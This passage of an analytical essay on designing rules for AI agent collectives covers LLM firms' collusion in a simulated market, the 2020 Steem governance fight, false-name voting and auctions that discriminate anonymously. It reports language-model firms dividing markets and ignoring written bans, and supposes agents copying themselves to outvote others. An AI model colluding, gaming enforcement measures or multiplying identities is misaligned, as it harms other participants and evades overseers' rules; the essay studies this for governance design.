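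The penalties began with a warning and rose to fines of 35, 75 and then 100 percent of a round's profit, with suspension from the market as a last resort. Firms could earn relief by improving their conduct. Each firm received a notice of its own status and its competitor's every round.

The researchers measured collusion by concentration, which is the sum of the firms' squared shares of a product's output, and by how unevenly each firm split its production between the two products. They compared both measures with the values expected without collusion, then placed each run in a tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). In the example above, dividing the market raises concentration from 0.54 to 1, an increase of 86 percent, which counts as severe because it is above 80 percent.

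| Measure | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Each column covers 90 runs, 15 for each of six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Monitoring with penalties lowered the average tier in all six pairings. The written ban had no consistent effect. It lowered the average from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini.

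The firms did not simply obey once penalties existed. The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took action in 81 of the 90 runs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the logic with a simple condition. If colluding brings a firm an extra Δπ in profit, p is the chance of a penalty and S is the size of the penalty, then a profit-maximizing firm has no reason to collude when

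pS ≥ Δπ.

In the example, Δπ is about $356 a round. A 35 percent fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630, which deters collusion if the chance of paying it is at least 56 percent. At the top rate, a 20 percent chance is enough. With only a written ban, S is zero, so no amount of monitoring satisfies the condition.

However, the third condition differed from the second in more than penalties, because its status notices also advised firms to diversify across products. A firm that follows this advice lowers its measured specialization even if it is still holding back output to keep prices high. The program also penalized firms based on concentration and specialization, so firms were under pressure to improve the same measures the researchers used to judge success. Total profits fell from about 79,800 without rules to 66,800 with penalties, which could reflect stronger competition, the fines themselves,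 or both. A fourth condition with the same notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines contributed.

### Where to enforce a generality constraint

A generality constraint that exists only in the agents' prompts would be the same kind of written ban. If the prompts told A, B and C not to pass targeted rules, they would still gain from cutting off D and would face no penalty for ignoring the instruction. This is an inference, because the Cournot firms made production decisions and did not vote on laws.

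Rehm's due-process note shows that text can influence votes, though the models still approved some of the removals it forbade. Those voters had no stake in whether any particular peer was removed, whereas the Cournot firms lost money by obeying. Perhaps agents follow a written rule more readily when they have little to gain from breaking it. If so, the rule would be least effective against a faction.

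The operator of an AI collective has a simpler remedy than fines, because the program that counts the votes and puts laws into effect can reject targeted ones. A, B and C would then gain nothing by voting for such a law. A regulator can't easily ban collusion between firms in advance, because each firm's output may be legal and only the pattern over several rounds is suspicious. In Emergence World, the Town Hall Administrator could check for targeted laws, since it already reviews every proposal. But the Administrator is a language model, so the reliability of its review depends on its judgment.

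Enforcement still has to single out individuals. In one Cournot run, the second firm was paying 100 percent of its profits in penalties while the first was in good standing. This is consistent with a general rule if the first firm would have received the same penalties for the same conduct. Because the system keeps a permanent record of each case and penalty, an auditor could check this by running a permutation test on the two firms' histories.

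That audit would not detect disguised targeting through an enforcement threshold, where someone sets the threshold to target a particular party. In the example, firm 1 supplies 64 percent of product A under honest competition because its costs are lower. A rule that fined any firm with more than 60 percent of product A would fine firm 1 every round and never fine firm 2. The rule passes the test because firm 2 would also be fined if it sold that much. Firm 2 would therefore have a strong reason to propose it.

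In the Cournot market, the researchers set the thresholds before the main experiment began, so neither firm could do this. *Institutional AI*, a companion paper with the same main title (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026), argues that designers should rely on this kind of external structure because a model may not have absorbed the values its developers intended. The aim is an environment in which complying is each agent's best choice. AgentCity, still a proposal, would also keep agents from controlling its basic rules. Both approaches limit what a faction of agents can do by giving more power to whoever designs the system.

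### Rules found by automated search

Designers could also let a search program write the rules. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) divided six agents in a small grid world into a Shelter team, which needed wood, and a Market team, which needed stone and gems. Every ten turns, the simulation eliminated whichever agent had contributed least to its team's project. That rule is anonymous, like the rule against the agent with the lowest balance, and it rewards an agent for sabotaging others.

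A language model repeatedly rewrote the agents' constitution, and the program kept the versions that scored best. If P is the share of the projects completed, V the share of agents that survive and C the frequency of conflict, all between 0 and 1, the score is

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C).

The search began with a constitution that required agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and put their own survival first. It scored zero, and no agents survived. A constitution based on being helpful, harmless and honest scored 0.249, and one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote with full knowledge of the game scored 0.332. The best evolved constitution scored 0.556, close to the maximum of 0.6.

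Its seven rules require agents to deposit needed resources immediately, stay above the elimination threshold, gather when empty-handed, go where their team's shortage is largest, share any surplus, announce only rich finds, and attack or steal only if attacked in the same turn. Social activity such as messaging made up 0.9 percent of the agents' actions, compared with 62.2 percent under the helpful, harmless and honest constitution.

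A ban on names would have excluded a harmless rule and allowed a harmful one. The evolved constitution mentions both teams by name, but only to direct wood to Shelter and stone and gems to Market, which suits both. The harmful rule, to attack "the opposing team", named neither. It was anonymous between the teams because it gave both the same instruction, so swapping the teams would also swap the attackers and targets.

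The search was unlikely to produce a rule that favored one team, because the score depended on both projects equally. The agents never voted on the constitution either, so no faction could shape it. But the score gave individual agents little protection. It counted how many survived, not which ones, and at most two of the six could survive. A constitution that sacrificed the same four agents every time would have scored as well as one that gave every agent an equal chance of surviving, if the agents did the same amount of work under both.

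## The Steem takeover and the problem of multiplied votes

In 2020, two factions with millions of dollars at stake fought for control of Steem, a blockchain (a shared record of accounts and payments that many computers maintain together). Each faction used its time in power to freeze or take the other's coins. The factions were made up of people and their companies, not AI agents, but they acted on one another through software, and a faction of agents could copy most of their moves.

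Steem hosted a social network, Steemit, whose users earned coins for popular posts. Li, Xu and Duan (2023) describe Steem's voting system in *Characterizing Coin-Based Voting Governance in DPoS Blockchains*. Holders gained votes by locking up, or *staking*, their coins, and elected a committee of 21 validators, who kept the record and decided which software to run. Any change needed the approval of 17 validators. Each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, and each one received the full weight of the holder's stake, so the largest bloc could win every seat. If one bloc had 51 coins and another had 49, and each voted for its own 21 candidates, the first bloc's candidates would get 51 votes each and the second bloc's would get 49.

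### The freeze and the takeover

On February 14, 2020, the chairman of Steemit Inc., the company behind the network, announced its sale to Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain called TRON. The company owned a large stake that it had mined in Steem's earliest days, when it had an advantage over everyone else. It had promised to spend these coins on development and not to vote with them, and according to CoinDesk (2020) it had never voted with them. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (2024) puts the stake at 30 percent of all coins, but figures that Steem's validators published later imply about 65 million coins, or 18 percent.

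The validators acted before Sun did. A majority of them installed software that froze the stake at 22:00 UTC on February 23, according to *Wolf Witness Statement* (2020), which a validator posted that day. Their joint announcement, *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, names five accounts and lists twelve operations that the software would no longer process for them, including voting, selling and transferring coins. The validators cited the old promise and conflicting statements about the new owner's plans. They called the freeze temporary but set no end date.

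Some readers replied that the validators could have blocked voting with the stake without blocking its sale. Defenders of the freeze answered that the owner could then have moved the coins to a new account and voted from there. Either way, the freeze was plainly a targeted rule, and even a simple ban on rules that name their targets would have forbidden it.

Sun's side got around the freeze with coins that exchanges were holding for customers who trade them. The Block's *Tron takeover?* reports that three exchanges staked more than 42 million STEEM on March 2. Steemit's candidates took the top 20 places and lifted the freeze, which let Steemit vote with its own stake as well. The takeover lasted less than an hour. Li and colleagues found that a single voter's absence could have changed at most a fifth of the committee seats before February 2020, but nearly all of them in March.

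Changpeng Zhao, the head of the exchange Binance, said he had approved what he thought was a regular upgrade. Huobi, another exchange, said TRON had warned it of an imminent attack on the network, according to The Block's *Justin Sun stands by TRON's decision to overturn community governance rule* (2020). Both exchanges then backed away from the vote. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, called the episode a "de facto bribe attack", in which exchanges give customers convenience and take their votes.

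Steemit's *An Open Letter to the Community* (2020) defended the takeover by objecting to targeted rules. It described the freeze as an attack on "a handful of very targeted accounts" and warned that the same group could do this to anyone. Steemit promised to return control to the community within about six weeks. A generality constraint would not have stopped the takeover itself, which singled nobody out, because Steemit had won an election under rules that applied to every coin alike.

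### Hive and the seizures

Steemit's opponents soon won back some seats, and neither side could reach 17. The former validators then left and, on March 20, launched Hive, a copy of Steem with the same accounts, posts and balances, except that some accounts began with no coins. The announcement said the founders would exclude the Steemit stake and anyone who had both "actively contributed to" and publicly supported the centralization of Steem.

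The code applied a broader test, which retinox quotes in *Do it for Hive*. An account received nothing if it held more than 1,000 staked coins, had voted for at least two of Steemit's validators (or had let someone who had done so vote on its behalf), and had not withdrawn those votes before the founders announced Hive. The test did not require a public statement of support. The founders used a script to list the accounts that met it.

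The test names nobody, but it fails the ban on closed classes because the deadline had passed by the time anyone learned of the test. It also caught people who had not taken Steemit's side. One had split his votes between the factions because he didn't understand the dispute, and another had used all 30 votes without checking who the last few candidates were. A third, who had built a popular tool for Steem users, had voted for both sides to try to calm the conflict. *Witness Update* was written by a validator who had argued against the test inside the group but ran the software anyway.

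Excluded users could appeal to Hive's coin holders, but they had no Hive coins, so they could not vote on their own appeals. *Hive Hardfork 24* reports that Hive later gave coins to accounts it had excluded by mistake and to a few others whose individual appeals succeeded, but that the holders refused to include the excluded group as a whole.

The people who stayed on Steem counted 326 excluded accounts and 83.2 million coins, about 23 percent of the supply. If Steemit's share was still about 65 million, everyone else on the list lost about 18 million. Hive's defenders replied that nobody had lost anything, since excluded users kept their Steem coins and the founders owed them no gift on a new network. Critics noted that the software had first copied every balance and then moved the excluded coins to a common fund. A generality constraint in Steem's rules could not have settled this dispute,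 because it would not have bound the people writing another network's rules.

By April 5, Steem's new validators had frozen eight accounts holding 17.6 million coins, then worth about $3.2 million, as *Steem Witnesses Freeze $3.2M in Latest Tit-for-Tat With Hard Fork Insurgents* (2020) reports. Steemit had condemned this kind of freeze in February. The validators' *Steem Consensus Witness Statement* (2020) gives the criteria in general terms. One covers any account that had supported more than ten validators running Hive's software during the split, with more than two million coins behind its votes. The statement then names the eight accounts, and a commenter complained that the criteria should have produced a much longer list.

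On May 20, the validators took the coins of 64 listed accounts. In a third *Steem Consensus Witness Statement*, they accused the owners of "criminal activities", although no court had heard the case. CoinDesk's *Steem Hard Fork Confiscates $6.3M, Community Immediately Takes It Back* (2020) gives the total as 23.6 million coins. Soon afterwards, somebody moved the coins to another exchange, apparently to return them to their owners. Sun denied any involvement in the seizure.

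| Date in 2020 | Action | How its authors chose the accounts | Coins affected | Would a generality constraint forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 23 | Freeze of Steemit's stake | Five names | 65 million | Yes |
| March 2 | Replacement of the validators | They chose none | None directly | No |
| March 20 | Exclusion from Hive | Steemit's stake, plus a list based on past votes | 83.2 million | Only if it bound Hive's founders |
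| By April 5 | Freeze of Hive supporters | Past conduct, then eight names | 17.6 million | Yes |
| May 20 | Seizure | 64 names | 23.6 million | Yes |

A written ban could not have blocked these measures, because any 17 validators could install software without the constraint and there was no higher authority to object. At most, it would have made violations easier to recognize, which matters in Weingast's model of mutual defense. Binance and Huobi might have hesitated if Steem's rules had defined what counted as an attack.

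### Would the ban have blocked legitimate defense?

A ban on targeted rules would have stopped the validators from freezing Steemit's stake. Eight days after the freeze, Steemit took over the network, as the validators had feared. The takeover doesn't settle whether the freeze was justified, because Steemit said it acted in response to the freeze, and nobody can know what Sun would have done without it.

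General rules could have achieved much of the same result if Steem had adopted them early enough. Commenters on Steemit's letter pointed out that the software already had a command that let any account give up its own votes after 30 days. Steemit could have used this command years earlier to make its promise binding, and the community could have asked exchanges to use it too.

Hive adopted another general defense at its launch, a 30-day wait before holders could use newly staked coins to vote for validators. Under this rule, the exchanges, which staked coins on March 2, could not have voted with them until April 1. The wait would not have affected Steemit's own coins, which were already staked.

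A change to the ballot would have dealt with both. On TRON, voters must divide their voting power among the candidates they support. If Steem had used this rule, Steemit and the exchanges would have had to spread all 107 million of their coins over 17 candidates to win 17 seats, at about 6.3 million each. Their opponents could have held five seats, enough to block any change, with about 32 million coins. They probably had that many, since they later fought Steemit to a stalemate. The rule would have protected every large minority, including Steemit, without naming anyone.

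None of these defenses returns stolen property. *RE: Softfork 0.22.2*, a validator's defense of the freeze, cites an earlier change to Steem's software that recovered stolen funds. Ethereum made a similar change on a larger scale in July 2016, after an attacker exploited a flaw to take investors' money. Its developers changed the record to move about 12 million ether from two named contracts into a third, from which investors could reclaim it. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reported that about 85 percent of the miners running Ethereum adopted the change at first. A strict ban on rules that name particular accounts or contracts would have prevented the change and left the money with the attacker.

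A group can allow for such cases by adopting a general procedure beforehand. A rule might let an independent panel return any member's coins after a finding of theft, with notice and a chance to reply. The validators who froze Steemit's stake had no such procedure, so they wrote the rule, judged the case and enforced the decision themselves.

A later case shows that even a clear general rule can omit an essential detail. When Juno, another blockchain, launched, it gave free coins to holders of a related currency, up to 50,000 per account. One investor collected far more than that through about fifty accounts. In April 2022, Juno's coin holders voted to take all but 50,000 of his coins. A generality constraint would have forbidden the vote because it targeted one man, but supporters could argue that they were only enforcing the original limit. The investor replied that he had been investing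 for clients. If so, each client might have been entitled to a separate allowance. Juno had treated all accounts equally but had never settled whether the limit applied to an account, its manager or the people whose money it held.

### Why votes follow coins

Juno's trouble is the reason blockchains rarely give each account one vote. Anyone can open a thousand accounts in minutes, so a vote by account would go to whoever opened the most. When votes are weighted by stake, a holder with 100 coins has 100 votes whether the coins are in one account or ten.

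That protection disappears when votes are not proportional to coins. Suppose a group tries to restrain the rich by giving each account votes equal to the square root of its balance. An account with 100 coins gets 10 votes, but 100 accounts with one coin each get 100 votes in total. Fixed thresholds have the same weakness. In *RE: My accounts are on the Hive blacklist*, a Steem user objected to Hive's limit of 1,000 staked coins and asked whether people should now split their stakes among several accounts before the next blacklist.

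Voting by stake satisfies anonymity, because two holders who exchange balances also exchange votes. But it gives power to the rich and to anyone who can borrow from them. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) examined four organizations that vote by token and found that in each, the three or four largest holders could have decided almost every proposal. An outsider would have had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to change most results.

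Such a takeover can cost less when few holders vote. In July 2024, attackers used 29 accounts to win a vote at Compound, a lending service that its token holders govern. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) reports that they bought most of their tokens through exchanges over four months and borrowed another 118,089 from Compound itself. Of the 682,191 votes in favor, 563,591 arrived in the last 34 minutes, too late for opponents to respond. The paper recommends general remedies, such as extending the vote when turnout jumps near the deadline or accepting only "no" votes at the end. Compound instead gave someone the power to veto proposals.

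Weighting votes by stake kept people from multiplying their votes for Steem's committee, but the requirement of 17 approvals was a safeguard only if the validators were independent of one another. One party that controlled 17 seats could meet it alone. Steemit's opponents called its 20 validators "sock puppets", accounts that look like separate people but are controlled by one. Li and colleagues found that a single voter dominated nearly the whole committee for months.

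### Majority rule and false names

The difficulty goes deeper than blockchains. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that when a group chooses between two options, simple majority rule is the only voting rule that meets four reasonable conditions. Write each vote as +1 for option X, −1 for option Y or 0 for an abstention, and the result as +1, −1 or 0 for a tie. The conditions are:

- The rule gives exactly one result for every possible set of votes.
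- The rule is anonymous, so exchanging two voters' ballots leaves the result unchanged.
- The rule is neutral between the options, so reversing every vote reverses the result.
- If X is winning or tied and one voter moves toward X, then X wins. The same holds for Y.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. If the numbers are equal, reversing every vote leaves them equal, but neutrality requires the result to reverse, so it must be a tie. If one abstainer then votes for X, X wins by the last condition, and further votes for X keep it ahead. The option with more votes therefore always wins.

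May's theorem takes the list of voters as given. Suppose agents A and B want a rule that gives them the whole budget, and C, D and E oppose it. The rule fails three to two. If A and B each start a copy that registers as a new member, the same rule passes four to three. Both votes satisfy all of May's conditions. In general, a faction of f members facing m opponents needs m − f + 1 copies to win, which here is two.

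A and B can gain without passing a targeted rule. Suppose the collective has already adopted "Every agent gets the same share", which meets even the requirement of equal effect. If A and B each register a copy, there are seven agents and each share is about 14.3 units. A, B and their copies then receive 57.1 units in total, up from 40, while the total for C, D and E falls from 60 to 42.9. If the other three also copy themselves, each original agent and its copy again receive 20 units between them, but the group has to run ten programs instead of five. Equal treatment of identities therefore protects members only once the group has decided what counts as one member.

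In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2008), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asked which voting rules can withstand multiplied votes. A rule is *false-name-proof* if no voter can ever gain by casting extra votes under other names. Conitzer also required that nobody gain by not voting, and that the rule be anonymous and neutral. With two options, even the most responsive rule that meets these conditions chooses an option outright only if every vote favors it, and otherwise flips a fair coin.

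To see why, let p(x, y) be the chance that X wins with x votes for it and y against, where x and y are both at least 1. An extra vote for X can't raise p, or X's supporters would cast a fake one. It can't lower p either, or a real supporter would do better by not voting. So p doesn't depend on x, and by the same argument it doesn't depend on y. Neutrality makes p equal to ½ when the vote is one against one, so it is ½ for every divided vote.

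Under this rule, A and B gain nothing from their copies, because a coin toss would have decided the vote anyway. But their chance of taking the whole budget has risen from zero to one half. Any agent, including D, could do just as well alone by proposing a rule that gives itself everything. It would win half the time, and it could propose the rule again after each loss.

Dropping neutrality allows a safer rule, where a proposal passes only if everyone agrees and the existing rules otherwise stand. Copies don't help here either, since no number of them can outvote one member who votes no. But this rule gives every member the minority veto from the debate over Buchanan's amendment, which would let any agent hold up the whole group.

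Putting a price on extra identities helps more. Conitzer and Liad Wagman showed in 2008 that if each extra vote costs something, there is a false-name-proof rule for two options that almost always picks the majority's choice in a large electorate. That result assumes each cheater acts alone. If the members of a coalition can share the cost of their false votes, the best available rule follows the majority much less reliably. A faction is such a coalition, and an agent can often copy itself for little more than the price of computing time.

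### Deciding what counts as one member

An AI collective could base membership on credentials, stake or operators. *Personhood credentials*, which Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024, let people prove to an online service that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person only one, which limits how many accounts anyone can open. But people can sell or lend their credentials, and whoever relies on them has to trust the issuer. A collective could use these credentials to count the humans behind its agents, but it would still have to decide how many votes the agents should have.

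Agents could carry identifiers, which would let an auditor trace what each one did but would not settle the vote in the example. A and its copy are two running programs, and each could hold a valid identifier. The issuer would have to decide whether copies count as one member, and for how long. Two copies that start with identical memories may have different tasks and interests a month later. Counting them as one member would then leave one of them unrepresented, while counting every copy as a new member would again let copying multiply votes.

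Weighting votes by stake avoids these questions. If the five agents weighted votes by computing time, A could not gain votes by dividing its 20 units among several copies. But in this collective the votes also decide who gets computing time. If A and B acquired 51 of the 100 units, they could vote themselves the other 49 under any rule that favors the largest holders, and each unit they took would make their majority safer. Keeping the voting stake separate from the computing budget would prevent this. The operator would still have to forbid lending stake, or a faction could borrow votes as the attackers did at Compound.

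If each operator, meaning the person or company that runs an agent, has one vote, copying agents adds no votes. If one firm runs A and B and three others run C, D and E, the first firm has one vote out of four however many agents it starts. But it might register new companies and assign an agent to each. Companies cost more to create than accounts, and their owners leave records, but the collective would need someone to check who owns them. Steem's users suspected that one party ran Steemit's 20 validators, but they could not remove the validators on suspicion alone.

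Giving each operator one vote would also treat a firm with one small agent and a firm with a thousand large ones as equals, which the larger firm might not accept. The method doesn't help when one company runs the whole collective, as in most of the experiments with language models, because all the agents would share a single vote cast by the company.

A waiting period can support any of these methods but can't replace them. If new members had to wait 30 days to vote, A and B could not create a majority overnight, but they could still prepare one in advance, as the buyers at Compound did for four months. The wait would also prevent agents that exist for only an hour from ever voting.

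A faction can exploit any definition of a member. Suppose agents C, D and E run on the same language model, while A and B each use a different one. A and B could propose counting agents that run on the same model as one member, and they could give a respectable reason, since copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. The proposal names nobody, yet it would turn their minority of two against three into a majority of two against one.

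## Auctions whose rules name no bidder

A collective can divide its computing time by auction instead of by vote, and an auction can easily ignore names because it needs only a list of bids. Deb and Pai (2017) proved in *Discrimination via Symmetric Auctions* that a seller who may use only anonymous rules can still produce almost any discriminatory outcome. They had government contracts in mind. California and Michigan forbid favored treatment by race, sex or ethnicity in public contracting, and opponents have successfully challenged auctions that openly favored certain groups. The main policy response has been a suggestion that public bodies use anonymous auctions.

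Deb and Pai call such an auction *symmetric*. Each bidder secretly submits one number as its bid. The highest bid wins if it reaches a minimum that is the same for everyone, and ties are broken at random. The same formula sets every bidder's payment. Bidder i pays p(bᵢ, b₋ᵢ), where bᵢ is its own bid and b₋ᵢ lists the others' bids, and shuffling the others' bids doesn't change the amount. The definition includes ordinary auctions, but it also lets the seller charge losers, pay them, or choose the formula after studying how each bidder tends to bid.

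### A surcharge that finds its target

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is always a best strategy, because a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If agent A values an hour of computing time at 8 and agent B values it at 4, A wins and pays 4.

The auction could add a rule that charges 2 extra to everyone whose highest rival bid is below 6 and pays 2 to everyone else. A's only rival bids 4, so A pays 6 in total. B's rival bids 8, so B loses the auction and receives 2. The seller still earns 4, and the rule has moved 2 units from A to B. Neither agent gains by changing its bid, since its extra charge or payment depends only on the other's bid.

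The rule is anonymous, so if A and B exchanged values, B would pay and A would receive. But anyone who knows that A usually outbids B also knows who will usually pay, as with a tax bracket that only one worker's income reaches. The rule can even treat the two agents differently when their values are the same. When A values the hour at only 5, it still expects a low bid from B and so expects to pay a surcharge, whereas when B values the hour at 5, it expects a high bid from A and so expects to receive a payment. Nobody bids against itself, so a strong bidder faces weaker rivals than a weak bidder does, and the seller can build this difference into the payments.

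### Choosing the winner anonymously

The surcharge changes only what the agents pay. Deb and Pai's method can also change who wins, as they show with the auction that Roger Myerson designed in 1981 to maximize a seller's expected revenue. Myerson's auction gives each bidder a score,

v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v),

where v is the bidder's value, F(v) is the probability that its value is v or less, and f(v) is the probability density at v. The bidder with the highest positive score wins.

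Suppose A's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 2 to 4, and B's anywhere from 1 to 2. With v as the bidder's own value, A's score is 2v − 4 and B's is 2v − 2. If A values the item at 2.7 and B at 1.8, A scores 1.4 and B scores 1.6, so B wins. B wins a quarter of the time, although it never values the item more than A does. The seller accepts this because the risk of losing makes A pay more.

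Deb and Pai reproduce this outcome with a formula that mentions neither bidder. Each bidder bids its score, and the higher bid wins. A bidder who bids b, up to 2, pays 5b/2 + b²/4 if the rival bids below 1, and receives b/2 if the rival bids 1 or more. A bid above 2 costs 2.50. A bid of 1 costs 2.75 against a low rival bid and earns 0.50 against a high one, so its average cost depends on which bidder makes it.

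| Bidder | Chance that the rival bids below 1 | Average payment for a bid of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | ½ × 2.75 − ½ × 0.50 = 1.125 |
| B | 1/4 | ¼ × 2.75 − ¾ × 0.50 = 0.3125 |

Myerson's auction requires exactly these averages, so neither bidder gains by pretending to have a different score.

The same method works at other bids. Choose a cutoff, and let q_A and q_B be the probabilities that A and B bid below it. A bidder pays L when its rival is below the cutoff and H when its rival is at or above it. The average payments are then

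P_A = q_B · L + (1 − q_B) · H

P_B = q_A · L + (1 − q_A) · H.

The seller decides what P_A and P_B should be and solves for L and H, which is possible whenever q_A and q_B differ. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

L − H = (P_A − P_B) / (q_B − q_A).

So the more alike the two bidders' bids are, the further apart L and H have to be. In the table, the average payments differ by 0.8125 and the probabilities by 0.25, so L and H are 3.25 apart. If the probabilities differed by only 0.01, L and H would have to be more than 81 apart.

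### The general theorem and its exceptions

Deb and Pai extend this method to any number of bidders and to a large class of outcomes called *hierarchical mechanisms*. In these, an index function, which may differ between bidders, converts each bidder's value into a score that never falls as the value rises. The highest positive score wins, and each bidder's average payment gives it no reason to misstate its value. If the score equals the value, the item goes to whoever values it most. If the seller adds 3 to one bidder's score, that bidder gets a subsidy of 3. The class includes nearly every mechanism used in applied economics.

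By the theorem, a symmetric auction can reproduce a hierarchical mechanism, with the same winner and the same average payments, unless two bidders have the same score distribution but must pay different average amounts for the same score. These exceptions are rare, because a slight change to one index function removes them.

One of the exceptions is a policy that a fair-minded seller might want, which is to cancel one bidder's advantage exactly. Suppose A's value is equally likely to lie anywhere from 1 to 2 and B's anywhere from 0 to 1, and the seller adds exactly 1 to B's score. The policy requires charging A and B different average amounts for the same bid, but no symmetric auction can do this because their scores now have identical distributions. Subsidies of 1.50 and 1.01 are both possible, but at 1.01 the auction would need payments about 50 units apart for a bid in the middle of the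 range, when the item is worth at most 2.

The theorem also assumes that one item is for sale, that bidders' values are independent, and that bidders care only about their average gain. It assumes that the seller and the bidders know how likely each value is for every bidder. Deb and Pai require only that the desired outcome be one equilibrium of the auction, which may have others.

That last assumption matters for copies of the same AI model. Two copies with the same kind of task have the same distribution of values, but the theorem depends on their bids, so a seller could still favor one copy through an equilibrium in which that copy bids more than the other for the same value. Since the rules and the copies are both symmetric, the auction also has a matching equilibrium that favors the other copy. The seller would have to make both copies expect the first equilibrium.

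### Asking bidders who they are

Discrimination is much easier if the seller can ask bidders for more than a number. Deb and Pai describe an auction in which each bidder reports an identity along with a value, and the seller favors whoever reports being A. If B also claims to be A, the seller punishes both. B therefore does best to tell the truth as long as A does.

The device is formally anonymous, because swapping two bidders' messages swaps their outcomes. Its rules do contain a name, but the seller could replace "A" and "B" with "red" and "blue" and get the same result, as long as everyone expected A to answer "red". Deb and Pai set the device aside because it would be easy to challenge in court. Someone running a platform for software agents may not have that worry, so a generality constraint should limit what agents must report as well as how the rules describe them.

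Azrieli and Jain (2018), in *Symmetric mechanism design*, examined the same question for mechanisms in general, including votes and the assignment of indivisible goods. They found that symmetry typically restricts the designer very little if each participant's strategy only has to be best given how the others are expected to act. But symmetric mechanisms can produce only symmetric outcomes if the strategy has to be best whatever the others do. Chen and Knyazev (2023) published a comment on the article.

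The surcharge auction meets the stricter standard, and its outcome is symmetric, since exchanging the agents' values exchanges their payments. But A still pays and B still collects, because their values differ predictably. The stricter standard does rule out some favoritism, such as always giving the item to A when both agents value it equally.

### Restricting the payments

Deb and Pai argue that a regulator who wants to restrain a seller has to limit the auction format further. One simple limit is that losers neither pay nor receive anything, as in most real auctions. This blocks the surcharge auction, because B loses and receives 2.

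Applying the surcharge and discount only to the winner would not restore the effect. If B won, it would pay its rival's bid plus 2, so with a value of 4 it would bid only 2. A would then win and pay 2 + 2 = 4, the same as without the rule, and B would get nothing.

The same limit rules out Myerson's auction in the example where A's value lies between 2 and 4 and B's between 1 and 2. A bid of 2 always wins for A and wins half the time for B. Whichever wins, the losing bid is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 2. If only winners pay, the bid must therefore cost A exactly twice as much on average as it costs B. But Myerson's auction requires average payments of 2.50 from A and 0.75 from B.

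However, this example is unusual. Deb and Pai show that with two bidders, a seller can implement almost every hierarchical mechanism even if the rules ban charging or paying losers. The seller may have to subsidize some winners to do this, so a regulator could also require every winner to pay something.

Deb and Pai analyze four other limits in an online appendix. The table gives their effect on the same example.

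| Limit on payments | Is Myerson's auction still possible? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A higher bid by the rival never lowers a bidder's payment | No | A faces lower bids than B does, so A could not pay more than B for the same bid |
| A higher bid of one's own never lowers one's payment | No | As a bid rises from 0 to 1, A's average payment must rise 3.6 times as much as B's, and the limit allows at most twice as much |
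| Winners never pay more than their value, and losers pay nothing | No | A bid of 2 must cost A 2.50 on average, but B may make the same bid when its value is only 2 |
| Payments never jump as bids change | Yes | The seller can replace the jump at a rival bid of 1 with a steep slope |

The third limit matters most for bidders with small budgets. In the surcharge auction, if A's value fell to 5 while B's stayed at 4, A would pay 6 for something worth 5, and B would pay 2 and receive nothing. But an entry fee weakens this limit, because a seller that has already collected a large fee can give back different amounts in the auction, so that nobody pays more than its value at that stage.

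Another approach restricts the results of an auction instead of individual payments. *Imitation Perfection* (Mass, Fugger and colleagues, 2020) responds to Deb and Pai by proposing a rule for public procurement. The rule ensures that in every equilibrium, bidders with the same distribution of values and the same actual value have the same expected gain. This would rule out the equilibrium that favors one of two identical copies. A corrigendum adds an assumption about how payments behave near a bid of zero.

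When all bidders are alike, some auctions satisfy the rule and also maximize revenue or total benefit. When bidders differ, Mass and colleagues report that the rule conflicts with both goals. The rule also guarantees nothing to a bidder whose distribution of values is unlike anyone else's, as A's is in these examples.

### What anonymity costs the seller

In the example where one bidder's value is from 2 to 4 and the other's is from 1 to 2, Myerson's auction earns the seller about 2.17 on average. A second-price auction with the best fixed minimum price, which is 2, earns 2, or 92 percent as much. Deb and Pai's anonymous formula also earns 2.17, so anonymous wording costs the seller nothing in theory. The seller loses revenue when it has to use a simpler auction or avoid discriminatory outcomes.

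In *Optimal Discrimination-free Auctions*, Chen and Knyazev (2025) identify the most profitable auction that avoids discriminatory outcomes. It is a second-price auction in which the losing bids determine the winner's minimum price. In their model, when bidders differ, this auction earns strictly more than it would with any fixed minimum.

A small example shows why losing bids help. Suppose A's value is 4 or 10 and B's is 1 or 5, all four combinations are equally likely, and agents buy when the price equals their value. The best fixed minimum is 10, which only A can pay, and it earns 5 on average. If the minimum is instead 10 when the losing bid is 1 or 5, and 5 when the losing bid is 4, the seller earns 10 whenever A's value is 10, and 5 when A's value is 4 and B's is 5. The average rises to 6.25, as much as Myerson's auction would earn. The losing bid identifies the loser and therefore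 the winner, so the rule can set a different price for each agent without using a name.

A seller that doesn't know which bidder is which has less use for a rule that names bidders. Tang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Mechanism Design with Anonymous Information*, model a seller that has only anonymous data, such as past sale prices, and wants to maximize its worst-case revenue. Randomly relabeling the bidders never lowers the revenue the seller can guarantee, so it can use an anonymous auction without reducing that guarantee.

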